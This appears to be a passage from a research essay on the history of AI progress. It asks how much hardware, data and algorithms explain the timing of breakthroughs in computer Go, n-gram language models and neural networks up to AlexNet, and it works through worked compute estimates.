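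MoGo's developers also measured directly how much a better method helped. They kept the number of play-outs at 70,000 per move and replaced purely random moves with ones that answered the previous move according to simple local patterns. The win rate against GNU Go rose from 41 to 80 per cent, about 300 Elo points. At 54 to 100 points per doubling, that is a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 8 to 50, before allowing for any speed lost to pattern matching. *MoGo*, by Gelly, Wang and colleagues, records a rise under the same conditions from 65 per cent in August 2006 to 81 per cent in November. Developers can improve a program that quickly only if they can test each new idea over hundreds of games.

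### Slow machines or a missing rule?

Crazy Stone ran about 17,000 random play-outs a second from an empty 9×9 board on an ordinary PC. At that rate, it would run about 4.1 million in a four-minute game. The table shows how long the same number would have taken on Brügmann's machines, assuming "several hundred" means 500 and "a few seconds" means four.

| Machine | Play-outs per second | Time for 4.1 million |
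|---|---|---|
| 286 PC, 1993 | 8 | 6 days |
| IBM workstation, 1993 | 125 | 9 hours |
| AMD Athlon PC, 2006 | 17,000 | 4 minutes |

Nine hours of computing per game was too slow for playing against people but feasible for an experiment. Brügmann remarked that Monte Carlo calculations in physics often run for days or weeks. If he had known the rule for growing the tree, he could have shown on a workstation that it worked.

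Inventing the rule by trial and error would have been much harder on the 1993 workstation. To tune his back-up formula, Coulom ran 524,288 play-outs from each of the 1,500 positions, and he repeated the process a few times. One round comes to 786 million play-outs, which would take about 13 hours at Crazy Stone's speed but ten weeks on the workstation. Kocsis and Szepesvári, however, derived their rule mostly from theory, starting from a slot-machine formula that dates from 2002. That formula's principle of optimism comes from a 1985 paper by the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins.

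Going from 125 to 17,000 play-outs a second in 13 years means growth of about 46 per cent a year. At that rate, a machine from early 2000 would have been about twelve times slower than one from 2006. MoGo's results with five seconds instead of sixty show that, on the slower machine, it would still have won about a quarter of its games against the GNU Go of 2006. That is respectable for a program with almost no knowledge of Go, and probably enough to have started the rush of 2006 several years early.

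By this estimate, slow hardware accounts for roughly the first half of the 13 years and the missing rule for most of the second. The estimate is rough because it uses Brügmann's round figures and attributes all of the speed-up to hardware, though some of it came from better code. Running Crazy Stone on a 1993 workstation would be a cleaner test, as people have done with modern chess programs on old PCs. The proportions might change, but faster machines alone could not have closed the gap, because adding more plain play-outs eventually stops improving play.

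### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

After 2006 the programs improved quickly. Gelly and colleagues report that the best conventional programs were ranked 6 kyu on a popular Go server, and that by the start of 2011 a program using tree search had reached 4 dan. That is a gain of nine ranks in less than five years. Grace estimates that programs gained about one rank a year on average over three decades, with around half of the gain due to hardware. On the full board, programs still needed a large head start to beat top professionals. In 2009 MoGo beat one of them, Zhou Junxun, after starting with seven extra stones.

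AlphaGo, from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, reached the level of the best human players by adding deep neural networks. One network proposed promising moves, which narrowed the selection step, and another estimated the winner directly from the position. AlphaGo still ran play-outs and averaged their results with the second network's estimate. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 the following year. Thompson and colleagues count 1,920 ordinary processors, 280 GPUs and 48 TPUs (Google's own chips for neural networks), and estimate that together they had at least 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue.

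AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned entirely from games against itself, starting from random moves. It still searched a tree, but it dropped play-outs and relied on a neural network to judge each new position. DeepMind reported that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, and that it played on four TPUs while the older program had used 48. Most of the compute had moved into training. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

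Later in 2017, AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs just to generate its practice games. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program that examined 60 million. AlphaZero did almost all its computing in training, whereas Brügmann's Gobble had no training and did all its computing during the game.

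### Exchanging search for training

In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones measured how far training compute can replace search during play. He trained many small AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and used board sizes from 3×3 to 9×9. He then had the programs play one another with varying amounts of search. With ten times the training compute, a program could play at the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, until there was hardly any search left to remove.

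Extra training is worthwhile only if the program will play enough, because training happens once while search happens at every move. Suppose training takes 100 units of compute and all the program's future searches take 1,500. Ten times the training takes 1,000 units and reduces the search to 100, so the total falls from 1,600 to 1,100. If the program would need only 300 units of search without the extra training, that training would use more compute than it saved. The break-even point is about 960 units of search.

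Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time, close to the 65 per cent that Grace gives for Go programs with twice the search. Each extra row and column on the board raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold. These results come from one game on small boards, and the exchange rate of 10 to 15 may not hold elsewhere. Language models can also often make up for less training by reasoning longer before they answer.

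Go soon needed less hardware as well. By 2019, three or four powerful GPUs were enough to train an open-source program from random moves to amateur dan strength on the full board in a few days. DeepMind's next system, MuZero, learned to play without the rules programmed into its search, and DeepMind later used a version of AlphaZero to look for faster ways to multiply matrices.

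## Why did learning from very large data sets arrive when it did?

A program that learns a language needs sentences from people, unlike AlphaZero, which made its own training data by playing against itself. Until the 1990s, few of those sentences existed in a form that computers could read. The basic idea for learning from them is much older. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov counted by hand how often vowels and consonants followed one another in 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. From the 1970s, IBM's speech recognisers did much the same with words, and by 2007 Google was doing it with two trillion words.

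### Counting word sequences

A *language model* assigns a probability to a piece of text, usually by estimating how likely each word is given the words before it. The simplest kind counts *n-grams*, sequences of n consecutive words. *Language Models* (Boyd-Graber, 2011) starts with a training text of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the estimated probability of "am" after "I" is 2/3. Multiplying the estimates for every word gives the probability of a sentence.

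The next word is easier to predict from a longer sequence of preceding words. In the counts used as a teaching example in *Language Models* (Zettlemoyer, 2013), "door" makes up 0.06 per cent of the words after "the", 5 per cent of those after "close the" and 24 per cent of those after "please close the". The usual measure of a model's accuracy is *perplexity*. A perplexity of 100 means that the predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words. Boyd-Graber reports that models trained on 38 million words had a perplexity of 962 using single words, 170 using pairs and 109 using triples.

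But longer sequences also need a bigger table, since a vocabulary of V words has Vⁿ possible n-grams. Yuret (2006), in *Using Google as Language Model*, puts English at roughly 100,000 words, which makes 10 billion possible pairs and 10¹⁵ possible triples. If each count takes four bytes, a table with a cell for every possible sequence needs this much storage:

| Vocabulary | Pairs | Triples | Sequences of five |
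|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 4 MB | 4 GB | 4,000 TB |
| 10,000 words | 400 MB | 4 TB | 400 million TB |
| 100,000 words | 40 GB | 4,000 TB | 40 trillion TB |

Nearly all of these cells would hold a zero, so programs store only the sequences that occur. A text of a billion words contains at most a billion different three-word sequences. Each takes 16 bytes to store, for three word IDs and a count, so together they take up at most 16 GB.

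The zeros are still a problem for prediction. "I like" never occurs in the three training sentences, so the model gives "I like ham" a probability of zero, although it is good English. *Smoothing* rules deal with this by moving some probability from sequences that occurred to ones that did not. The other remedy is more text, but Yuret estimates that a typical noun occurs once in 10,000 to 50,000 words, so seeing it a thousand times can take 50 million words, or about 250 novels.

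### Speech and translation at IBM

From 1972 Frederick Jelinek led a group at IBM that treated speech recognition as a statistical problem. For each candidate sentence, the program multiplied the probability that somebody would say it by the probability that saying it would produce the recorded sound. The first probability came from a language model. In 1983 Jelinek, Lalit Bahl and Robert Mercer described a model trained on 1.5 million words of laser patents, with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. In new text from the same collection, 23 per cent of the three-word sequences had never occurred in the training text. Mercer later recalled that even a million words of computer-readable text had been hard to find.

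In the late 1980s Peter Brown, Mercer and others in the group applied the same approach to translation. To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e),

where P(e) comes from the language model and P(f | e) is the probability that e would be translated as f. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a patent filing by Google engineers, start from the same formula. It works for any pair of languages. Suppose the Spanish phrase is "la mesa pequeña", and the translation model gives 0.3 for "the table small" and 0.2 for "the small table". If the language model gives one in ten million for the first and one in 100,000 for the second, "the small table" wins by a factor of 67.

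Estimating P(f | e) requires the same text in both languages, and the IBM group used the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament. In an experiment published in 1990, the group limited the vocabulary to 1,000 English and 1,700 French words to keep the task manageable. It trained the translation model on 117,000 sentence pairs and the language model on 12 million English words. The program then translated 73 new French sentences, 48 per cent of them acceptably. Three years later the group was using 1.8 million sentence pairs and vocabularies of 42,000 and 58,000 words, which allow 2.4 billion pairings of an English word with a French one.

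Warren Weaver, an American mathematician, suggested statistical translation in 1949, but researchers soon dropped the idea, citing theoretical objections. In a 1990 paper, the IBM group argued that the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. The group noted that computers were by then 100,000 times faster than in 1950 and had hundreds of millions of bytes of storage.

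Space was still tight. In 1992 the group counted n-grams in 366 million words of text and found 75 million different three-word sequences, which would fill 1.2 GB at 16 bytes each.

### A billion words

The web ended the shortage of raw text. By 2001 it held more than 500 billion readily accessible words by some estimates, yet most language researchers were still comparing their methods on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested the effect of using more text. They worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker, so they chose the task of picking the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Training examples for this task don't need to be labeled by hand, because well-edited text already contains the right answer.

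Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They trained four learning methods on larger and larger portions of it, and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy, averaged over ten sets of confusable words, rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training text, all the way to a billion words. Anyone who stopped at a million words could easily have missed this. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, they plot accuracy up to that point on a linear scale, and the curve seems to be flattening out.

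The crudest method in the companion paper uses only the words on either side of the gap. If that pair of neighbours occurs in the training text, the method picks the word that appeared between them most often. Otherwise it uses just one neighbour. Trained on ten million words, this method beat every other method trained on one million. It was also among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, so a researcher who compared methods on the usual amount of text could have picked the wrong one for larger amounts. Another of the five methods could not run on more than 100 million words.

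More text would not have fixed every error. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57 per cent of them, an informative word was missing from the training text, a problem that more text might fix. But 42 per cent came from contexts that were ambiguous given the few clues the program used.

For most tasks, people also have to label the data. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of a billion words would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour. (Computer-vision researchers later paid for labels on a large scale, for the ImageNet collection of photographs.) Letting the program label its own examples helped at first, but adding too many made it less accurate. Its accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 per cent with a million correctly labelled words to 97.2 per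 cent when it added examples from another 100 million, and fell to 95.9 per cent with 500 million. A billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8 per cent.

### Two trillion words

The language model in a translation program needs only unlabeled text in the target language for training. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes such models trained at Google on up to two trillion tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks). The largest model contained 300 billion n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. The researchers compared two ways of scoring sequences missing from the training text.

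The refined rule, Kneser-Ney smoothing, subtracts a fixed amount from every count and redistributes the probability this frees. A word's share depends on how many different words it follows, not on how common it is. For example, "Angeles" may be frequent, but it follows only "Los", so it gets a low probability after any other word. The calculation takes several passes through the data.

The crude rule, which Brants and colleagues named Stupid Backoff, just divides one count by another. If the sequence is missing, it drops the earliest word and multiplies by 0.4. For a word c after the words a and b, the score is

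S(c | a b) = count(a b c) ÷ count(a b) if "a b c" occurs in the text, and 0.4 × S(c | b) if it does not.

Suppose "close the hatch" never occurs, but "the hatch" occurs 50 times and "the" a million times. The score of "hatch" after "close the" is then 0.4 × 50 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.00002. If "the hatch" were missing too, the score would be 0.4 × 0.4 times the share of "hatch" among all words. These scores don't add up to one, so they are not probabilities and have no perplexity. A translation program can still use them because it only has to compare candidates.

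Training a model on 31 billion tokens took 400 machines eight hours with Stupid Backoff, a crude rule for filling gaps in the model's table, and two days with Kneser-Ney, a more refined rule. For the largest data set, Stupid Backoff took 1,500 machines a day, and the Google team did not train a Kneser-Ney model. Stupid Backoff produced worse translations than Kneser-Ney when there was little text, but approached its quality as the text grew. This makes sense, since a larger table has fewer gaps and the rule for filling them matters less.

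Boyd-Graber's lecture slides go further and show Stupid Backoff overtaking Kneser-Ney. That is fair only if Stupid Backoff gets more text, because Kneser-Ney was at least as good on the same text. Stupid Backoff can process six times as much text on the same machines, so it may come out ahead when there is plenty of spare text. More hardware favoured the simpler method here, although it usually favours the more sophisticated one, as it did in Go.

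### Data or better models?

Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), generalized from such results in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, arguing that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They argue that language has too many exceptions for a compact theory, so a program does better to store millions of specific cases. They compare the Brown Corpus, a carefully prepared collection of a million words, with the trillion words of web text that Google used to produce a set of counts it released in 2006. The web text is full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but they think its size more than makes up for that.

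"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" explains why speech recognition and translation made progress before other language tasks. People already transcribe speeches and translate documents for their own purposes, which leaves large numbers of worked examples. The paper therefore recommends using existing data instead of hoping for labelled data that doesn't exist.

The article drew objections within days. The Noisy Channel's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) lists several replies, including one titled "Strings are not Meanings". Banko and Brill's ambiguous cases give that objection some support. Outsiders also could not rebuild the models Google itself used, because its public release left out every sequence that appeared fewer than 40 times.

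A more technical objection is that better models were also worth a lot. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, combined many refinements and reduced perplexity by 38 to 50 per cent, depending on the amount of training text. Chelba (2017), in *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, shows what ten times as much data did for three models of search queries:

| Model | Perplexity with 10 billion words | Perplexity with 100 billion words |
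|---|---|---|
| Katz smoothing (an older rule) | 123.9 | 92.7 |
| Kneser-Ney smoothing | 114.5 | 87.9 |
| Neural network | 111.1 | 101.0 |

For the two smoothing rules, ten times the data reduced perplexity by 23 to 25 per cent, less than Goodman's refinements did. The comparison is loose because he used different text and much less of it. The extra data also halved the gap between the two rules. The neural network was the best model on the smaller data set and the worst on the larger one, probably because its size stayed at 4.1 billion parameters while the Kneser-Ney table grew from 4.1 to 24.5 billion. A model has to be big enough to make use of more data, so data and models are only partly alternatives. Chelba also warns that adding old data may not help, because what people search for changes.

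Chen and Goodman (1999) had already found that the amount of training data affected the ranking of smoothing methods more than any other factor they varied. Halevy and colleagues were right that researchers had neglected data, but their rule holds only for some models and within a limited range of data set sizes.

### Arithmetic, memory or text?

Counting takes little arithmetic. For IBM's 366 million words, tallying every single word, pair and triple comes to about 1.1 billion additions. A machine that managed only 100,000 a second would finish in three hours. (Training the translation model was harder, because the program had to go over the sentence pairs repeatedly to work out which words matched.)

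Memory was a more serious limit. If the table is on a disk and each addition has to wait 15 milliseconds for the disk, the same count takes 190 days. Programmers can avoid most of the waiting by sorting the sequences first, which puts identical ones side by side. But a speech recogniser's lookups can't be sorted in advance, so it needs the table in fast memory. Google made this possible by dividing the table among many machines. Its largest model took up 1.8 TB, which is only 1.2 GB for each of the 1,500 machines that trained it.

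Better programs also reduced the need for hardware. By 2013, one machine with 140 GB of memory could train a Kneser-Ney model on 126 billion tokens in 2.8 days. In 2007, Google had needed 800 machine-days for 31 billion tokens, so each machine-day now covered over a thousand times as much text. Price-performance growth of 1.3 to 1.5 times a year would explain only a 5- to 11-fold gain over those six years. The 2013 machine was also much larger than one of Google's, but a good part of the difference came from software that sorted data efficiently on disk.

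For IBM in the 1970s and 1980s, the lack of digital text was probably the biggest constraint. A model trained on 1.5 million words would have fitted on the machines of the day many times over. Digital text was scarce partly because computers were, since people produce it mainly by using them. Cheap PCs and the web later supplied both the text and the computing power to count its words.

Slow hardware and a shortage of text don't explain the delay after about 1995. Banko and Brill found that the average training set in one series of workshops stayed the same size from 1995 to 2000, while the web grew enormously. They blame the cost of labelling and the habit of testing every method on the same standard collections. For the task of choosing between easily confused words, labels were free, and the crudest method trained on ten million words beat all the others trained on one million. Ten million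 words take up about 60 MB, which would have fitted easily on an ordinary PC's hard disk in 1995.

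## Why did neural networks from the 1980s succeed only in the 2010s?

Training a neural network takes several operations for every connection, repeated for every example on every pass through the data, whereas counting a word sequence takes one addition. Researchers had a good training method, *backpropagation*, by 1986, and three years later a network trained with it could read handwritten digits from real envelopes. But AlexNet, a similar and much larger network, won the main contest in recognising photographs by a wide margin only in 2012.

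### How a network learns

A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the units below it by adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and adds up the results. It then passes the sum through a squashing function, usually an S-shaped curve in the 1980s. Without this function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. To train the network, a program feeds it examples with known answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

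Backpropagation works out how to adjust all the weights together. *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989) explains that it starts with the weights next to the output and works backwards. A simple example is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, ignoring the squashing function. The input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit has the value 1. The second weight is 3, so the output is 3. If the right answer is 2, the squared error is 1.

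1. The error grows with the output at a rate of 2 × (3 − 2) = 2.
2. The second weight multiplies the hidden value of 1, so its rate is 2 × 1 = 2.
3. The hidden value acts on the output through the second weight, so its rate is 2 × 3 = 6.
4. The first weight multiplies the input of 2, so its rate is 6 × 2 = 12.

The program now moves each weight by one hundredth of its rate, in the direction that reduces the error. The first weight becomes 0.38 and the second 2.98. The output drops to 2.26 and the squared error to 0.07.

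Running the network forwards takes one multiplication and one addition per connection. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, because each connection needs one calculation for how the error changes with its weight and another to pass the error down to the unit below. The total is 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per connection for each example. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* uses this rule. Testing a small change to each weight separately would give the same information, but a network with 60 million weights would need 60 million extra forward passes per example.

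### A digit reader from 1989

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a network built at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read American postal codes. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues) described a version that followed almost immediately and had a quarter as many adjustable weights. The researchers trained it on 7,291 handwritten digits from mail passing through Buffalo, New York, and 2,549 printed digits. Each digit was a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels.

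The design is a *convolutional network*. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and 576 units covering different patches share the same 26 weights, so once the network learns to detect a stroke in one place, it can detect it everywhere. The whole network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 different weights. With so few weights to set, it could learn from fewer than ten thousand images without simply memorising them.

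Training took 30 passes through the data, or about 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP by the rule above (6 × 98,442 × 9,840 × 30). It ran for about three days on a SPARCstation 1, a desktop workstation, which implies a speed of about 670,000 FLOP/s. The true speed was a little higher, since the group used a refined form of backpropagation that takes extra steps. The network misclassified 3.4 per cent of new digits. Rejecting the 5.7 per cent with the least certain classifications cut the error rate on the rest to 1 per cent. About half of the remaining mistakes occurred because an earlier program had separated the digits badly, which further training of the network would not fix.

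The hardware of 1989 was good enough for reading digits. Once trained, the network ran on a signal-processing chip in a PC and classified more than 30 digits a second.

At Carnegie Mellon University, Witbrock trained neural networks to recognise spoken digits. Training took around 10,000 passes through the data, and each run lasted about a week on a Convex C-1, a small supercomputer. He and Zagha thought that continuous spoken English would need a simulator several orders of magnitude faster. IBM lent them the GF11, an experimental machine with 566 processors. With 356 of the processors working, they got it to process 900 million connections a second, forwards and backwards. At that speed, three days of the digit networks' training would take about half a minute.

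The comparison overstates the GF11's performance, because its processors handled different examples and pooled their weight changes only afterwards. The usual method changes the weights after every example, and on some data it learns in far fewer passes. Witbrock and Zagha cited a text-to-speech network that learned in ten passes by updating after every example, and doubted that ten pooled changes could match it.

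### Training on graphics chips

Most of the work in backpropagation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can calculate the entries of the result in any order or all at once. GPUs already did much the same for the pixels on a screen. Two groups trained small networks on GPUs in 2005, but the gains in speed were modest because programmers still had to express every calculation as a set of graphics operations. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs.

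In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used a graphics processor (GPU) to train deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled examples using Gibbs sampling. The recent networks they looked up had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. They wanted 100 million, and the GPU reduced the training time for a network of that size from several weeks to about a day. For a network with 45 million weights, the GPU processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while a dual-core processor took more than a day. The GPU was about 70 times faster at that size, but only about 12 times faster for small networks.

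Raina and colleagues made the comparison fair by giving the ordinary processor the faster of two highly optimised libraries. To get the speed-up, they needed to rearrange the algorithm as well as use the GPU, so that the weights stayed in the GPU's memory. When they multiplied two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers on the GPU, calculation took 0.5 per cent of the time and moving the numbers in and out of its memory took the rest.

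In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used a GPU to train plain, old-fashioned networks, without convolution, by ordinary backpropagation. They trained them on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 digits from 1998. Before every pass, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped the images, so that the network rarely saw the same one twice. The best network had 12 million weights in six layers and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with the previous record of 39.

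A difference of four digits could easily be luck. It matters more that a method from the 1980s did at least as well as everything researchers had invented since, and that nobody had tried it. Cireşan and colleagues give two reasons why nobody had. Deep networks had not seemed better than shallow ones at first glance, and training large ones on ordinary processors was almost impossible. The training times support the second reason. The best network trained for 114.5 hours on a GPU that ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as the computer's own processor, so the processor alone would have needed about half a year. By their estimate, processors in 1998 were at least another 20 times slower, so the same training would have taken at least ten years.

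### AlexNet

The contest that AlexNet won used 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, each showing something from one of 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which every guess was wrong. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

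That result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2 per cent, still eight points better than the runner-up, which combined several classifiers. AlexNet is a convolutional network like LeCun's, with 650,000 units and 60 million weights in eight layers. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it for 90 passes through the training set, which took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards.

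Krizhevsky and colleagues needed two graphics cards because their network did not fit into the 3 GB of memory on one. They put half of the units on each card, and the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. The error was 1.2 percentage points lower than with a network about half as wide on a single card. They wrote that the size of their network depended mainly on GPU memory and how long they were willing to wait, and they expected better results from faster GPUs and bigger data sets alone.

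| Network | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader, 1989 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | SPARCstation 1 | 3 days |
| Cireşan's best network, 2010 | at least 6 × 10¹⁵ | one GTX 280 | 5 days |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | two GTX 580s | 5 to 6 days |

Training compute grew by a factor of 2.7 million, but training time hardly changed. Researchers seem willing to wait up to about a week for a run, and they size their networks to fit. AlexNet would have taken about 22,000 years to train on the SPARCstation at its 1989 speed.

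Part of the gain came from switching from ordinary processors to GPUs. AlexNet's two GPUs did about 1.5 million times as many useful operations per second as the SPARCstation, which is growth of 85 per cent a year over 23 years. Without the 40-fold advantage that Cireşan and colleagues measured for GPUs, growth would have been 58 per cent a year, and at that rate ordinary processors would have reached the same speed around 2020. That date is rough and probably too early, since Raina and colleagues had already noted in 2009 that single processors had stopped getting much faster. Video games paid for the development of GPUs, and AI researchers were lucky that the chips suited their work (Sara Hooker has called such luck a "hardware lottery").

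### AlexNet on a supercomputer from 1997

Rich institutions had fast machines long before students had GPUs, and one of them might have been able to train AlexNet in the 1990s. The fastest computer of 1997 was ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Training would have taken 5 × 10⁵ seconds, or just under six days, assuming ASCI Red did 10¹² FLOP/s and AlexNet required 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

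At the speed it reached on Linpack, a standard test that involves solving equations, the supercomputer ASCI Red would have taken 5.1 days to do the computation used to train AlexNet. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* gives that speed as 1.068 × 10¹² FLOP/s. OpenAI calculated AlexNet's training compute in two ways. Counting operations gives 1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 6, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations (OpenAI's own total, used for the 5.1 days, is 4.7 × 10¹⁷, presumably from less rounded inputs). The hardware gives a similar figure, since two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, running for five and a half days at a third of their peak, do 5.0 × 10¹⁷.

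Memory would not have been an obstacle. The training images, stored as 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, take up about 240 GB, and ASCI Red had 1,212 GB of memory and 12.5 TB of disk.

The estimate that ASCI Red could have trained AlexNet in 5.1 days is weak because it assumes the machine would run at full speed. OpenAI assumes that training on ordinary processors reaches 17 per cent of their theoretical peak. TOP500 lists ASCI Red's peak as 1.453 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so at 17 per cent the run would take 22 days. It might take even longer, because AlexNet adjusts its weights after every 128 images. To finish in 5.1 days, the machine would have to do that about twice a second, each time collecting changes to 60 million weights from thousands of processors. Cireşan and colleagues say they did not use a cluster of computers because of delays of this kind.

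In theory, even the GF11 of 1989, at 900 million connections a second, could have trained AlexNet in a little under three years. But hardware errors were so frequent while Witbrock and Zagha were writing their program for it that they added code to discard absurd weight changes.

A single run would also have been of little use, because such a network takes repeated attempts to get right. Krizhevsky and colleagues tried removing individual layers, using one card instead of two, and leaving out various refinements, and each comparison took at least one more run. They also lowered the learning rate by hand whenever progress stalled. If the whole project took 200 full-sized runs, which is a guess, it would have required nearly three years of exclusive use of ASCI Red at the Linpack speed, or 12 years at 17 per cent of peak.

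ASCI Red was not available for training neural networks. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*, it provided the analysis needed to maintain nuclear weapons without underground tests. A student in 1997 might have had a PC with one Pentium Pro processor, while ASCI Red had 7,264. At the chip's peak speed, that PC would have taken 75 years to train AlexNet once. In 2012, two gaming graphics cards did it in less than a week, so a student could start another run the next week.

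Better methods would also have shortened the ASCI Red run. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 a network needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet. With that reduction, the run would have taken under three hours at the Linpack speed.

### Data, tricks and disbelief

The supercomputer of 1997 would have had too few labelled pictures to train on. Earlier collections contained tens of thousands of images, while ImageNet, which appeared in 2009, grew to 15 million. Its makers took pictures from the web and hired people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Labelling doesn't require a fast computer. If three people look at each picture for ten seconds, 1.2 million pictures take 10,000 hours of work, or $100,000 at $10 an hour, which is little compared with the price of a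 supercomputer. It would have been harder to find over a million varied digital photographs before people had put them on the web. The data could therefore have been collected a few years earlier, but probably not in 1997.

AlexNet needed that much data because of its size. Even with 1.2 million pictures it tended to memorise them, so Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on random crops and mirror images. This multiplied the number of different training pictures by 2,048, though many were nearly identical. Without the crops, they write, they would have had to use much smaller networks. Researchers had already used this method for recognising digits. It added almost no training time because the computer's processor made the crops while the GPUs were busy.

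They also used *dropout*, a new method that switches off a random half of the units in some layers each time the network sees an example. This stops units from relying on particular other units, so the network memorises less. A programmer in 1989 could have written dropout in a few lines of code, and it helped even LeCun's network when Andrej Karpathy retrained it in 2022. But dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps for AlexNet, and people whose training runs already take a week have little reason to look for methods that take twice as long.

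Replacing the squashing function is the clearest case of an improvement that could have come decades earlier. The slope of the standard S-shaped curve is never more than a quarter. Backpropagation multiplies by this slope at every layer, so after eight layers the signal used to adjust the lowest weights may have shrunk by a factor of 4⁸, or 65,536, unless large weights make up for it. AlexNet's units output the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not, so the slope is 1 for positive sums. On a set of small images, a network with these *rectified linear units* reached the same training error as one with S-shaped units in a sixth of the steps. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise.

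At the usual growth in price-performance of 1.3 times a year, the new units' sixfold speedup is worth about seven years of hardware progress. They would also have been easier to compute on older machines. The GF11's processors could not divide or calculate exponentials, so Witbrock and Zagha had to look up the S-shaped curve in a table of 256 values and interpolate. The new units only need to compare a number with zero, which the processors could do directly. Still, Cireşan and colleagues matched the digit record with an S-shaped function, so the new units saved a lot of computation but were not necessary for success.

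The lack of better starting weights was even less of an obstacle. Both groups started with small random numbers. For some years many researchers had thought deep networks needed the layer-by-layer training on unlabelled data that Raina and colleagues were speeding up. AlexNet did without it, and speech recognition turned out not to depend on it either. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) notes that networks starting from random weights did as well as any on several tests, and that the new systems closely resembled much older ones, with more computing power, more data and better ways of adjusting the weights.

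Disbelief in neural networks may also have delayed them, but its effect is harder to measure. According to Cireşan and colleagues, research on the MNIST digits had moved towards support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible gap and are usually easier to train. This happened even though a convolutional network had set a record on the same digits in 2003, with an error of 0.40 per cent. Slow hardware cannot explain why researchers lost interest in a method that was outperforming others, at least on small images.

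But some people never stopped believing in neural networks, and they can serve as a test. A group in Berkeley kept enlarging its speech networks in the late 1990s. Ellis (1998) lists the results for recognising broadcast news:

| Hidden units | Hours of recordings | Training time | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% |

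The group also improved the labels along the way, so size does not explain all of the improvement. Doubling both the network and the data again would have quadrupled the arithmetic, and the run would have taken about 12 weeks. In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) were surprised at how well such a simple system worked, and found the best ratio of data to weights for a given limit on training time. Each doubling helped less at the largest sizes, and their networks had only one hidden layer, so a faster computer might not have led them straight to the systems of the 2010s. But it would have let them try many deeper designs. In September 1998, Ellis reported, a network with 800,000 weights took them 11 days to train on special hardware, which was too slow for that kind of testing.

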